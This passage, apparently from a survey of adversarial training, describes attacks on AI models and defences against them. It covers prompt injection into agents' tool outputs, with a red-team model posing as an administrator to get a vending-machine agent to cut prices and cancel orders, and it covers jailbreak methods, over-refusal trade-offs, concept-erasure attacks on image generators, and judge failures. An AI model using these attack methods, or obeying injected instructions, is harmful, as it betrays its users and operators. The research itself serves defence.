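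The targets are mostly agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search, email or a file system. GPT-Red may alter a single tool response (the text a tool returns to the agent) or a small set of files that carry no special authority. For example, it can change the text of one web page that the agent reads, but not how the search tool works or the user's standing instructions. It is usually given the user's latest message and the original text to be altered. It can also query the defender a limited number of times, and is sometimes given everything the defender did in response.

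This set of allowed changes resembles the perturbation set for images in that the attacker starts from an original and may change only a marked part of it. But the text in that part can be almost anything, and the attacker's goal might be to make the agent leak private data, run untrusted code or delete files.

Training repeats seven steps:

1. Choose a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender to carry it out.
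2. Choose where the attack will go and what it should achieve, and give the attacker the information it is allowed to have.
3. Let the attacker try out drafts on the defender and submit a final version.
4. Check that the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task from that point.
6. Score the attacker on whether it achieved its goal, and the defender on whether it resisted and finished the user's task.
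7. Update both models.

The defender must also finish its task, so its score usually isn't the opposite of the attacker's, and this game too departs from the zero-sum form. The task requirement discourages the defender from stopping work whenever it reads something suspicious, because an agent that did so would resist every attack but earn a low score.

The third step turns each attack into a search. In a test with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that refining one attack over successive queries succeeded more often than using the same number of queries for independent attempts. Training then improves the attacker's search. In one case, GPT-Red wrote a program to test many variants at once.

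The checks in the fourth step matter because a learning attacker will exploit any loophole in the rules. Programs and language models check, for instance, that an altered tool response has the expected format and length. For jailbreaks, which are a smaller part of the training, they reject prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation, because the defender would reveal nothing new by complying. The attacker still found some loopholes, commonly ambiguous cases in which the defender behaved reasonably but the automatic scoring counted a violation.

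### A population of defenders

In early runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including earlier OpenAI models with different weaknesses. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on another, which suggests the attacker was adapting to each defender.

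They also compared self-play with two frozen attackers, one of which could query the defender. They used a smaller GPT-5-series model and tasks in which a user message tries to override the developer's instructions. The defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up most robust on attacks kept out of training. The attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist one approach, then rose again as the attacker found another.

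That pattern could also arise if the attacker kept returning to old attacks that the defender could no longer resist. To check, Wallace and colleagues tested attackers from various stages of training against defenders from various stages. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, old or new, which is good evidence that the attacker was making real progress, at least on these tasks. Attackers trained alone did well mainly against the defender they had trained on.

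### GPT-Red against people

To compare models with human attackers, Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025, removed the human-written attacks, and had models write new ones. The defender was GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender, and considerably better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red did best. Part of its lead over people therefore comes from being able to test its attacks freely. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

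They also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that was running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

Across ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 not trained to attack made similar progress on the easy ones. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder tasks. The training seems to have helped most on tasks where simple attacks fail.

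### Training GPT-5.6

OpenAI then added attacks written by GPT-Red to the reinforcement-learning tasks for GPT-5.6. It had used attacks from weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in the same way since GPT-5.2. Attack and update therefore also alternate across generations of models, since each attacker learns from older defenders and its attacks help train a newer one.

Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also held out one dataset from each kind of task and all the agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks on these held-out sets, depending on the set. The attacks were chosen to be hard, and scoring errors make 100% unattainable on some sets, but nearly half the attacks on the worst set may still have succeeded.

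The other results were better. When GPT-Red attacked each model afresh in the competition scenarios, its success rate fell with every generation from GPT-5.3 onwards, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the competition. One was first graded as a success, but a person checked it and found that the grade was wrong. The human attacks were written before GPT-5.6 existed, so the result shows more about how the model handles known attacks than about how it would handle an attacker who adapts to it.

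The 4% figure is an average over attempts, and a real attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and deployed systems have further safeguards that this test left out. The test also used the same attacker whose attacks had helped train the model. A newly trained attacker, or one built differently, would be a harder test.

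The largest single improvement was against attacks that imitate the model's private reasoning so that it treats planted instructions as its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had been trained to give developers' instructions priority over users', but not against a strong automated attacker. But the two models are several generations apart and differ in more than their exposure to GPT-Red. The controlled self-play experiment is better evidence that a trained attacker helps, though it used a smaller model and a narrower set of tasks.

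Google DeepMind dealt with the same kind of attack in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Wallace and colleagues group that report with earlier work that either prompted its attackers without training them or trained them on narrow goals in a few environments. They consider GPT-Red's main advances to be its wider range of tasks and the amount of training.

They still describe robustness as "far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks than on written prompt injections. X-Teaming's success against Self-RedTeam and MAGIC suggests that multi-turn attacks need particular attention.

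## How is it used on image generators?

Developers of image generators face a similar problem to developers of chat models, because users can type any prompt and some pictures should never be generated. Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available text-to-image model. Its text encoder converts the prompt into vectors. Generation then starts from random noise. At each step, a second network, the UNet, estimates which part of the current image is noise, and the program removes a little of that noise until a picture remains. The prompt's vectors influence every estimate, so the same starting noise can become a church or a parachute depending on the prompt.

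Concept erasure fine-tunes an image generator so that it no longer draws a named concept, such as nudity, a painter's style or a type of object. The alternatives are filters, which users can get around, and retraining on a cleaned collection of pictures, which takes a great deal of computation (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*).

A widely used erasure method, ESD (erased stable diffusion), trains the model to steer away from the concept. Let N₀(x, c) be the noise that the original model predicts in image x for prompt c, and let ∅ be an empty prompt. For the erased concept c, ESD trains the new model to predict

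N₀(x, ∅) − η[N₀(x, c) − N₀(x, ∅)]

The term in brackets is the change that the concept's name makes to the prediction, and η sets how far to move in the opposite direction. If one entry of the prediction is 0.2 with no prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity", then with η = 1 the new model should predict −0.1.

This changes how the model responds to the name and similar wordings, but other inputs can still make it generate the concept. UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for a few tokens to add before a prompt, got an ESD model to generate nudity with 73% of the test prompts.

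### Erasure as a two-level problem

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, put the search inside the erasure process. With the current model's predictions written as N_θ, their method, AdvUnlearn, solves

min over θ of L_erase(θ, c\*), where c\* = argmin over c′ ∈ T(c) of E‖N_θ(x, c′) − N₀(x, c)‖²

The search looks for an altered prompt c′ that makes the erased model predict what the original model predicted for the concept. T(c) limits how many tokens can change or how far their embeddings can shift. The update then applies the erasure loss to c′.

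Zhang and colleagues chose this form because it doesn't require the two objectives to be exact opposites, and they aren't. Suppose the update's target is −0.1, as in the example. An altered prompt that brings the prediction to 0.5 has a search loss of 0 and an update loss of 0.36. One that brings it to 0.8 has a search loss of 0.09 and an update loss of 0.81. The search selects the first prompt, although the second has the higher update loss. The training losses for text generators have the same mismatch.

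### AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder

Zhang and colleagues first added the search to ESD and changed nothing else, so they still trained the UNet. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 73.2% to 43.5%, but ordinary pictures got much worse. Their FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, rose from 18.2 to 26.5.

To prevent this, they added a retain set of 243 harmless prompts of the form "a photo of [object]" and a penalty that keeps the new model's predictions on these prompts close to the original's. This lowered FID to 19.9, but it also raised the attack success rate to 64.8%, eliminating most of the robustness.

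Training the text encoder instead of the UNet gave a better result. The text encoder has fewer parameters and converges faster, and other generators with the same kind of encoder can reuse it. With the search and the retain set, the attack succeeded 21.1% of the time and FID was 19.3. Plain ESD on the text encoder reduced the success rate further, to 3.5%, but its FID rose to 59.1, which means the images were too poor for the added robustness to be useful.

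The retain set has a large effect on the result. A language model had removed prompts likely to involve nudity from the retain set, and without this filter the attack succeeded 38.0% of the time instead of 21.1%. Raising the weight of the penalty from 0.1 to 0.7 improved the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, from 0.282 to 0.300, but it also raised the attack success rate from 13.2% to 36.6%.

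AdvUnlearn searches over embeddings, as continuous attacks on text models do. It takes 30 gradient steps before each of its 1,000 updates. Each update takes 78.6 seconds on one graphics card, so training takes about 22 hours. A fast variant uses a one-step search and needs 12.1 seconds per update. Attacks on the resulting model succeeded 28.9% of the time, and its FID was 19.9. The fast variant seems a reasonable compromise for someone with little computing power.

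### RACE searches at one denoising step

Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, continued to train the UNet and made the search much faster. Their method, RACE, relies on a diffusion model's ability to classify pictures. To classify a picture, one adds known noise n to it and has the model predict n under several descriptions. The description with the smallest error is the model's label for the picture. A single noise level is often enough.

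An attacker can use the same error as a loss. Let z be a partly denoised image of the concept and c the text encoder's output for its name. RACE searches for

δ\* = argmin over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖n − N_θ(z, c + δ)‖²

This makes the erased model treat c + δ as a good description of the forbidden picture. The search uses ordinary PGD with ε = 0.1 and 10 steps. In tests on ESD models, a shift found at one denoising step was enough to bring back nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches.

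The update moves the prediction for c + δ toward ESD's target, which RACE computes from the unaltered c. When the target also used c + δ, the pictures were worse, with an FID of 33.1 instead of 25.2, and ordinary test prompts produced slightly more nudity.

The table compares each method with plain ESD under UnlearnDiffAtk. Attack success rates are percentages. The two papers used different numbers of images for FID and different scales for the CLIP score, so these two measures are comparable only within a row.

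| Method and concept | Attack success: ESD | With search | FID: ESD | With search | CLIP: ESD | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn, nudity | 73.2 | 21.1 | 18.2 | 19.3 | 0.302 | 0.290 |
| AdvUnlearn, Van Gogh | 36 | 2 | 18.7 | 17.0 | 0.304 | 0.308 |
| AdvUnlearn, church | 60 | 6 | 21.0 | 18.1 | 0.300 | 0.305 |
| RACE, nudity | 80 | 47 | 18.9 | 25.2 | 0.793 | 0.745 |
| RACE, Van Gogh | 36 | 4 | 19.2 | 20.7 | 0.800 | 0.802 |
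| RACE, church | 68 | 38 | 19.7 | 23.9 | 0.790 | 0.773 |
| RACE, violence | 79 | 68 | 21.6 | 28.7 | 0.783 | 0.737 |
| RACE, illegal acts | 85 | 80 | 21.5 | 24.9 | 0.785 | 0.759 |

Both methods nearly eliminate Van Gogh's style with little loss of image quality. AdvUnlearn does better on nudity and churches, and it reduces image quality less. But AdvUnlearn differs from RACE in the network it trains, the retain set and the search, so the table can't show which of these differences matters most. Kim and colleagues tried to limit the loss of quality by penalising changes to the model's parameters. On nudity, this lowered FID only from 25.2 to 24.4, while the attack success rate rose from 47% to 62%.

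### Stronger searches

Yin and colleagues later tested several erasure methods side by side, including their own, S-GRACE. STEREO alternates between searching for token embeddings and updating the model to erase the concept. S-GRACE trains the text encoder and adds a term that keeps the search close in meaning to the concept. The table gives success rates for nudity in percent. CCE is an attack that learns a new token embedding from pictures of the concept.

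| Method | Unaltered prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | CCE | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 5.0 | 47.0 | 71.1 | 72 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.8 | 21.1 | 57.8 | 1,170 |
| STEREO | 3.5 | 31.0 | 5.6 | 40 |
| S-GRACE | 2.1 | 12.7 | 59.9 | 4 |

Plain ESD took 40 minutes, so RACE's search less than doubles the training time, while AdvUnlearn takes about 29 times as long as ESD. Much of the difference arises because AdvUnlearn prepares a new noisy image at every search step, while RACE reuses one image for the whole search. But reusing one image makes the search less effective. In a separate test on partly erased models, searches that used fewer samples found embeddings whose pictures matched the concept less well.

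S-GRACE is much faster because its update doesn't need gradients through the UNet. Its extra search term seems essential, since the UnlearnDiffAtk attack succeeded 73.9% of the time without it. When Yin and colleagues removed the part of the loss that protects unrelated prompts, the attack's success rate fell to zero, but image quality worsened, with FID rising to 87.3.

CCE still defeats all of these methods except STEREO, whose training search is based on CCE. R2D2's protection was similarly narrow, but CCE's success against AdvUnlearn and RACE is a little more surprising because they also search over embeddings during training. Yin and colleagues attribute CCE's success against S-GRACE to its use of many more samples, so a weak inner search may be part of the explanation.

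Attack success rates depend heavily on the test. *UnHype* (2026) used 95 adversarial prompts and reported that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 3.4% of the time against AdvUnlearn, compared with 21.1% in the tests above. It reported 30.7% against RACE. *BARRIER* (2026) also gives 3.4% for UnlearnDiffAtk against AdvUnlearn, but 66.3% for CCE. Its own method, which has no adversarial training, was more vulnerable to UnlearnDiffAtk (37.9%) but much less vulnerable to CCE (13.7%). A low success rate for one prompt attack is therefore poor evidence that a concept has been removed.

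*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether erased concepts can be recovered without text. Its TINA+ attack, which works backwards from visual examples, recovered Van Gogh's style 76% of the time from the original model, 68% from AdvUnlearn and 46% from STEREO. Of six attacks that use prompts or embeddings, CCE succeeded 44% of the time on the same AdvUnlearn model, and the other five at most 2%. AdvUnlearn had evidently blocked most of the routes from text to the style but left the model's ability to generate it almost intact.

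VisualErase trains on pairs of pictures instead. For each Van Gogh-style picture, an editing program makes a realistic version of the same scene, and the model learns to denoise toward the realistic version both with and without a prompt. All seven attacks failed against the trained model, which had an FID of 14.7, compared with 14.0 for the original. This is striking for a method with no adversarial search, but the same researchers developed TINA+, and nobody seems to have attacked VisualErase with a search designed against it. An attacker who starts from pictures in the forbidden style also already has some of what the defence is meant to withhold.

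### Newer generators

Zhang and colleagues moved their trained text encoder into other generators without further training. The UnlearnDiffAtk attack's success rate fell from 95.7% to 16.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90.1% to 61.3% on DreamShaper, a less similar model. Yin and colleagues applied S-GRACE to the larger SDXL and reduced the share of unaltered test prompts that produced nudity from 11.3% to 5.4%. They give no attack results for SDXL, so it is unclear how much robustness carried over.

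More recent generators such as Flux replace the UNet with a transformer, the type of network used in chat models. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) found that the older prompt attacks rarely restore erased concepts in Flux. It argues that they fail because existing erasure methods for Flux suppress the model's attention to particular tokens. But light fine-tuning brought the concepts back, so they were still in the model. The failure of an old attack on a new architecture is weak evidence of robustness, much like the failure of PGD against defences that obfuscate gradients.

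Researchers have also extended erasure to video. Under four sets of attacks, *FADE* (2026) had the lowest attack success rates of the video methods compared. However, it wasn't tested against adaptive attacks on the component that decides which concept to suppress.

### How close is this to image classification?

RACE's search is nearly the same calculation as Mądry and colleagues', but its loss comes from using the generator as a classifier. Searching over continuous vectors is also more realistic for Stable Diffusion than for a chat service that accepts only typed text, because anyone who downloads the model can feed it vectors directly.

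A detector can also tell from the picture whether an attack worked, which is simpler than judging whether a long answer contains useful harmful information. However, AdvUnlearn and RACE use detectors only for testing. Their training losses compare noise predictions, so lowering the loss doesn't directly lower the number of failures the detector counts. Xiang and colleagues also found that NudeNet, the usual detector for nudity, often flags censored or harmless pictures, so some published attack success rates may be too high.

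The perturbation set fits less well, because a box around the vector for "nudity" does not contain every prompt that leads to a nude picture, and a broad concept may have no good central word. Kim and colleagues suggest that this explains RACE's poor results on violence and illegal acts, whose names matched the harmful test pictures less closely than "nudity" did. But adding three related words to the nudity erasure lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate only from 47% to 46%, and raised FID from 25.2 to 31.0.

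Erasing a region around one concept can also damage nearby concepts. When Kim and colleagues erased parachutes, a classifier recognised other requested objects in 41% of RACE's pictures, compared with 57% of ESD's. A robust image classifier also loses some accuracy on ordinary images, but it doesn't have to remove one class while keeping the rest.

The prompt search leaves out another input to an image generator, the random noise from which each picture starts. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) chooses this noise adaptively during erasure training. In an adversarial test with one starting noise per prompt, this reduced failures from 92 to 80 out of 200 for ESD, and from 107 to 76 for another erasure method, EAP. A prompt that looks safe with one starting noise may therefore still produce the concept with another.

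## How well do trained text models resist new attacks, and what do they lose?

Someone who wants a harmful answer from a chat model can try several attacks, and only one has to work. The average success rate across attacks doesn't show how often such an attacker would succeed. Suppose a tester runs five attacks on ten harmful requests and each attack succeeds on two of them. The average success rate is 20%. An attacker who tries all five gets answers to only two requests if the attacks all succeed on the same two, but to all ten if no two attacks succeed on the same request.

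*MIXAT* therefore proposes a union measure, which counts a harmful behaviour as broken if at least one attack in the test suite obtains it. Let s(b, j) be 1 if attack j obtains behaviour b, and 0 otherwise. With B behaviours, the measure is

(1/B) · Σ over b of [ max over j of s(b, j) ]

The union rate takes the maximum over attacks before averaging, as in Mądry and colleagues' formula, but it includes only the attacks in the suite. Adding another attack could raise the rate but never lower it, so it is still a lower limit on what a real attacker could achieve.

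The table reports the measure for Zephyr 7B and R2D2, which share a base model. The suite consists of a direct request, GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, persuasive rewording (PAP) and jailbreak templates written by people, each tried on 40 HarmBench behaviours. The last column covers 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, which tests for over-refusal. All figures are percentages, and the averages are calculated from the published rates.

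| Training | Average attack success | Union | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 90.0 | 100 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 21.1 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| C-AdvUL | 20.0 | 70 | 50.8 |
| Rephrasings only | 22.1 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| MixAT | 2.5 | 15 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 2.1 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

On average, R2D2 and C-AdvUL (the continuous method of Xhonneux and colleagues) each stop about four attacks in five. But an attacker who tries every attack in the suite still obtains at least 70% of the target behaviours from either model. R2D2 blocked GCG completely, but persuasive rewording succeeded against it 65% of the time and human templates 45% of the time. Human templates succeeded against C-AdvUL only 5% of the time, but PAP, TAP and PAIR each succeeded about 40% of the time.

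### Shifting around rephrasings

The paper introduces MixAT, which combines two searches. A language model first rewrites each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. The continuous search then starts from the embeddings of a rewritten request in about half the training batches and from those of the original in the rest. The search and the losses otherwise follow C-AdvUL.

Both the rephrasings and the shifts seem to be necessary. Training on rephrasings without shifts nearly eliminated PAP's success, but GCG still succeeded 55% of the time and human templates 57.5%. Alternating between plain rephrasings and shifts around the original request reduced the union rate to 22.5%, while applying the shifts to the rephrasings themselves reduced it to 15%. That last difference is only three behaviours, but the evidence is more convincing across a series of runs with different proportions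 of rephrasings, where applying shifts to the rephrasings usually gave the lower union rate.

The search for attacks also has to be repeated as the model changes. MixAT reports that generating all the attacks in advance, against the model before adversarial training, raised the union rate from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3 8B. This supports alternating between finding attacks and training on them, and is consistent with the failure of Jain and colleagues' early attempt, which trained on a fixed set of prompts.

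Training Zephyr this way takes four hours on two A100 chips and costs about $11, by the researchers' estimate, compared with $20 for C-AdvUL and $192 for R2D2. Adding GCG prompts to 10% of the training examples makes training about eight times as expensive. The added prompts lowered the union rate on all three models where the researchers tried them: from 15% to 7.5% on Zephyr, from 25% to 15% on Llama 3 and from 15% to 5% on Qwen2.5 14B.

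On the other models, MixAT keeps its advantage in robustness but mostly loses its advantage in usefulness. The table gives union rates and the share of XSTest's harmless prompts answered, both in percent.

| Model | Union: before | C-AdvUL | MixAT | Answered: before | C-AdvUL | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100 | 70 | 15 | 98.8 | 50.8 | 74.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 95 | 52.5 | 99.2 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
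| Llama 3 8B | 90 | 82.5 | 25 | 98.0 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 82.5 | 12.5 | 94.4 | 73.2 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 92.5 | 15 | 99.2 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 | 82.5 | 7.5 | 98.8 | 42.0 | 47.2 |

MixAT has a lower union rate than C-AdvUL on all six models, but it answers fewer harmless prompts on four of them. The most robust model, Qwen2.5 32B, refuses more than half of the harmless prompts. On Llama 3, MixAT had a union rate of 25% and answered 40.0% of the harmless prompts. The latent adversarial training model released by Sheshadri and colleagues had a union rate of 40% and answered 63.6%, so a developer could reasonably prefer either one.

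### The cost in usefulness

These losses barely show up on standard exams. MixAT lowered Qwen2.5 14B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 77.7% to 75.6%, but it lowered the model's score on MT-Bench's open-ended questions from 8.5 to 6.2. C-AdvUL lowered the MT-Bench score to 7.2.

The exam format explains much of the difference. Researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's words from the model's, so refusals may not appear. Xhonneux and colleagues add that ARC, a set of school science questions, is even less informative. Its scoring only compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, so a refusal can't appear.

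R2D2, which Xhonneux and colleagues had found to refuse harmless commands because of their grammar, is the clearest case. The MixAT paper later reported exam scores with and without the template. Adding the template lowered R2D2's score from 56.1% to 47.8% on MMLU and from 52.9% to 42.1% on the harder ARC questions. Zephyr without adversarial training lost only 0.6 and 4.3 points.

The evidence that polite wording gets harmful answers from R2D2 is weaker. When Xhonneux and colleagues rephrased harmful requests politely, R2D2 complied with five of 40 (12.5%). In the MixAT tests, it complied with three of 40 unaltered requests. The reaction to grammar therefore seems to have made R2D2 much less useful, while the extra weakness to polite requests may be small. The true rate for polite requests could be higher than 12.5%, because Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the automatic grader had marked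 several harmful answers as safe.

The other teams' tests described earlier suggest similar drawbacks. Latent adversarial training left some models refusing most harmless requests, and C-AdvUL made Mistral's ordinary answers much worse. Models trained with self-play generally refused less often but also stopped fewer attacks.

It isn't clear how much of this loss is unavoidable. In one MixAT run on Zephyr, every continuous search started from a rephrasing rather than the original request. That model answered 93.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts and had a union rate of 12.5%, both better than the standard version. The other model with no continuous shifts around the original requests, trained on plain rephrasings, answered 94.0%. Shifting short, direct requests may teach a model to refuse anything that resembles them. But these are single runs, and models trained with the standard MixAT settings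 and different random seeds answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the same prompts, so testing this explanation would require repeating the experiment several times.

A developer can also adjust the balance after training. MixAT leaves the original parameters W₀ alone and trains a small correction, the product of two matrices A and B. The released model can then use

W = W₀ + λAB

where λ = 1 applies the correction in full and λ = 0 restores the original model. On Zephyr, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness. Above 1, the model refused too much. This is a cheap way to choose a trade-off, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

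### How stable are the figures?

With 40 behaviours, a union rate of 15% means six failures, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 30%. That whole range is well below C-AdvUL's 70%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rank methods that differ by two or three behaviours.

Repeating an attack can also give a very different result. In the MixAT paper, three runs of PAIR on the same C-AdvUL model succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the time. The union rates in those runs were 70%, 40% and 55%, so the published 70% was the worst. MixAT's union rate in the same test varied only from 12.5% to 17.5%. Moderately robust models seem to be the hardest to measure, because eliciting a given behaviour depends on whether that run happens to find a good prompt.

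Attack success rates also depend on the attacker's helper models and the choice of requests. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 48% of the time in Mazeika and colleagues' tests, 60% in those of Xhonneux and colleagues and 7.5% in the MixAT tests. When the MixAT researchers used 40 harmful requests from XSTest instead of HarmBench, PAIR's rate against R2D2 rose to 87.5%. The same change lowered its rate against C-AdvUL from 42.5% to zero. MixAT withstood PAIR on both sets.

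A low success rate can therefore mean that the search for attacks performed badly. TAP prompts written against Zephyr without adversarial training worked on R2D2 25% of the time, while TAP prompts written against R2D2 itself worked 15% of the time. An attacker who knows the target should do at least as well as one who doesn't, because they can always use the other attacker's prompts. The search aimed at R2D2 had evidently missed working attacks.

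Two ordinary deployment choices also change the results. The MixAT researchers normally train and test models with their parameters rounded to 4 bits, which saves memory. Without rounding at either stage, the union rate rose from 67.5% to 90% for a C-AdvUL model they had trained themselves, and from 15% to 22.5% for MixAT. Temperature, the other choice, sets how randomly a model picks its words. Raising it barely changed the average attack success rate against the MixAT version of Llama 3, but it increased the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in ten tries, which matters because attackers can repeat a request.

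### Ordinary rewordings

All the methods described so far search for the worst change to a limited set of training prompts. Hu and colleagues argue that this set is too small. Earlier researchers had shown that a model which refuses a complicated attack string may still answer the same request when it is put in the past tense or in a language with little training data. Such prompts are ordinary text that the training didn't cover, and nobody has to optimise them against a particular model.

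Their argument splits the shortfall of adversarial training into two errors. Let W be the average worst-case loss over all the prompts that matter, Wₙ the average worst-case loss over the n training prompts, and Fₙ the average loss at the changes that the search actually finds on those prompts. Then

W − Fₙ = (W − Wₙ) + (Wₙ − Fₙ)

The first bracket is the data error and the second is the search error. Suppose that W is 3.0, Wₙ is 0.8 and Fₙ is 0.5. The true loss is then 2.5 higher than the low training loss. A perfect search would close only 0.3 of that gap, because the other 2.2 comes from prompts that were not used in training. Robust image classifiers face the same problem, since they need more data than classifiers trained only for accuracy, but a short list of harmful requests covers much less of its subject than a large photograph collection does.

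Distributional adversarial training, or DAT, tries to reduce both errors. It uses a diffusion language model, which learns the joint distribution of prompts and responses. An ordinary text generator only continues a prompt, but a diffusion model can also start from a response and fill in prompts that might have led to it. DAT works as follows:

1. Take a harmful response from the HarmBench training set.
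2. Have the diffusion model generate 1,000 prompts that could precede it.
3. Try these on the model under training, before adversarial training begins, and keep the 16 that a judge model rates as most effective.
4. Run the continuous search around each kept prompt and update the model on the result, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary requests.

Over 100 harmful behaviours, this gives 1,600 training prompts.

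Hu and colleagues support the method with the 2Mη theorem mentioned earlier, which limits the difference in average worst-case loss between generated and natural prompts. M is the largest size of the loss, and η is the distance between generated and natural prompts. If M were 5 and η were 0.05, the two averages would differ by at most 0.5.

The proof covers only prompts paired with harmful responses, although the main text presents the bound as covering the whole population of language. The bound therefore doesn't apply to harmless requests, including whether the model wrongly refuses them. It is also a bound on an average, so a jailbreak that almost never occurs in natural text can succeed every time without affecting it. DAT keeps 16 prompts out of 1,000, so it doesn't train on the distribution that the theorem describes, and the theorem leaves out the error from using a finite sample.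 Hu and colleagues don't estimate η, which would require knowing the true distribution of language.

The experiments suggest that the filter matters a great deal. With models matched for how many harmless prompts they answered, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour gave 78% robustness to new prompts from the diffusion model, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective and 46% for a single effective prompt. Hu and colleagues see this as evidence that the training prompts must come from the harmful part of natural language. Much of the benefit therefore comes from filtering, a step that the theorem does not include.

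### Testing distributional training

Hu and colleagues tested their models on 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench, another standard collection, and computed a union rate over five attacks. The attacks were GCG, PAIR, 1,000 repetitions of the direct request, 1,000 randomly altered versions of it, and prompts from the diffusion model. The table gives success rates on Llama 3 8B in percent. The fourth model was trained on the diffusion prompts without continuous search.

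| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random alterations | Diffusion prompts | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| C-AdvUL, modified | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

The second and fourth rows show the two errors separately. Continuous search around a fixed set of prompts stopped the random alterations but left the model vulnerable to the diffusion prompts. Training on diffusion prompts without the search did the reverse. Each method alone gave a union rate of 88%, while combining them gave 36%. On Qwen2.5 14B, DAT had a union rate of 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT and 93% for C-AdvUL.

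DAT's lead over MixAT comes almost entirely from the diffusion prompts. On the other attacks, the two methods are about equal, with MixAT slightly ahead on Llama 3. The diffusion prompts are the hardest test, but they come from the same kind of generator that produced DAT's training prompts, so the comparison favours DAT, just as testing with GCG favours R2D2. The result shows that DAT generalises to new prompts from that generator, but not that the data error is small in general. Hu and colleagues motivate DAT with past-tense and translated requests, but neither is among their five attacks.

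The test is also a useful check on MixAT. In the MixAT paper, the version with GCG had union rates of 15% on Llama 3 and 5% on Qwen2.5 14B. In this test, the released models' rates were 77% and 75%. The developers' results for familiar attacks held up well, with GCG and PAIR each succeeding at most 5% of the time, but a single new kind of attack broke three-quarters of the behaviours. A union rate depends on which attacks it includes, and this retest came from people with a competing method, who had good reason to look for an attack that MixAT didn't cover.

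Increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from one to 16 lowered the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. The share of harmless prompts the model answered changed little, staying low at around 40%. In the main comparison on Llama 3, DAT and C-AdvUL both answered 46.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and MixAT answered 45.6%. On Qwen2.5 14B, DAT answered 46.4% and MixAT 38.8%, but DAT lost more on the science exams. It scored 81.6% on the easier ARC questions, while MixAT matched the original model's 86.2%.

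These XSTest figures can't be compared directly with those in the MixAT paper. Hu and colleagues report that the untrained Llama 3 answered 66.0% of the harmless prompts, while the MixAT paper reports 98.0%. With baselines this far apart, only differences within one paper mean much.

### Judging the answers

A program can check a classifier's answer against the label. For text, researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe three problems with this method.

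Many automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when the text is harmless. Sheshadri and colleagues saw this error in their tests, and Xhonneux and colleagues saw the opposite one. Human judges can also be wrong, since a non-expert may not know whether dangerous instructions would work.

An attack can also fool the judge, which is itself a language model. If a prompt produces a strange or disguised answer, the judge may miss the harmful content, and the tester would then record a successful attack as a failure. The judge can also score an empty answer as a successful attack.

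The third problem arises when the defence and the test use the same judge. In the extreme case, a developer could run the judge on every answer before release and block those it flags as harmful. A test with the same judge would then show no failures, however many harmful answers it had missed. DAT has a milder version, because the judge that selects its training prompts also scores its final tests. If the judge fails to flag some kind of harmful answer, prompts that lead to it are less likely to enter the training set, and the tests won't count such answers as failures. A good way to look for this problem is to train with one judge and test with another, as Liu and colleagues did in their check on Self-RedTeam.

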